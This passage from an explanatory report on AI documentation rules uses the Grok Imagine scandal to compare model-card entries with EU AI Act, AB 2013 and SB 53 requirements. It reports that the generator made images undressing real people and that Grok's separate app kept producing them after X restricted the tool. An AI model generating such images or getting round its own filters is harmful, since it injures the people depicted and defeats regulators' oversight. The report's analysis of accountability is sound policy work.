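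| Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator | Opened an investigation of X | Whether X updated its risk assessment before changing the service, and how it removed illegal images |
| Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator | Opened investigations of X and xAI | Whether they used personal data lawfully and built safeguards into Grok |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter | An immediate end to the images, and whether xAI broke state law |

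A component-level card written before launch would have answered some of these questions. The filter's policy text would have shown whether xAI meant to block edits that undress real people. If the policy forbade them, the filter's recall on uploaded photographs would have shown whether it worked. A blank in either field would have suggested that nobody had tested the feature's most obvious misuse. Kale and colleagues later found no public card for Grok Imagine.

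Regulators also needed to know how many images people made, how quickly X removed them and what staff did once complaints arrived. That information could only come from logs and internal messages, not from documents prepared in advance. The safeguards also changed during the scandal. After X restricted the tool, journalists found that Grok's separate app would still make images of the kind X had begun to block, so a single card for "Grok" would have been wrong about one of the two versions.

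The law already required platforms to produce risk assessments, which were the closest documents to what the Commission and Ofcom wanted. It may not require one for a generator that isn't part of a large platform. Documentation under Article 53 wouldn't have replaced a risk assessment, because the standard form has no field for output filters or safety tests.

The AI Office would have stronger powers if the same thing happened today. Under the Digital Omnibus, it enforces the AI Act for AI systems inside very large platforms, such as X, and for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It can order a company to explain its system, keep records and admit inspectors, and it can appoint independent auditors. If a company refuses, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. These powers would let the Office obtain results that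 no published card contains, but usually only after somebody has reason to suspect harm.

### Which entries no law requires

The table compares the main entries of a component-level card with what the documentation laws require. The EU columns apply to general-purpose models without the open-source exemption. The last column covers only SB 53 because the New York and Illinois laws haven't taken effect.

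| Entry | EU: regulators | EU: downstream companies | EU: public | AB 2013: public | SB 53: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | If available | No | No | No | No |
| Parent model | If modified | If modified | If modified | No | No |
| Frozen component from another firm | No | No | No | No | No |
| Data sources | Yes | Types only | Summary | Summary | No |
| Collection dates | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
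| Checks for CSAM in the data | Yes | No | General description | Only as a purpose of cleaning | No |
| Measured error of data filters | No | No | No | No | No |
| Intended or excluded uses | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Safety test results | Yes, but no field in the form | No | No | No | Catastrophic risks only |
| Output filter's policy, threshold and error rates | No | No | No | No | No |
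| Results by demographic group | No | No | No | No | No |
| How the parts connect | Systemic risk only | Partly | No | No | No |
| Results with removable parts off | No | No | No | No | No |
| Tests to repeat after a change | No | No | No | No | No |

The answer for downstream companies is "partly" because Annex XII requires developers to explain, where applicable, how the model interacts with software that isn't part of it. A separate output filter could count as such software, but a developer could meet the requirement by describing how to connect the filter without reporting how much it misses.

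Six rows have "No" in every column, and five of them concern measurements or tests. The sixth, on the frozen component, would be the easiest to fix. The Commission could change the form to ask for every outside model in the generator, even those the developer has not modified. Most developers could answer that in a few minutes. Reporting error rates would take more work, because someone has to label the images and run the tests, but a developer that wants to show that its safeguards are adequate under the EU's new ban will need many of the same figures.
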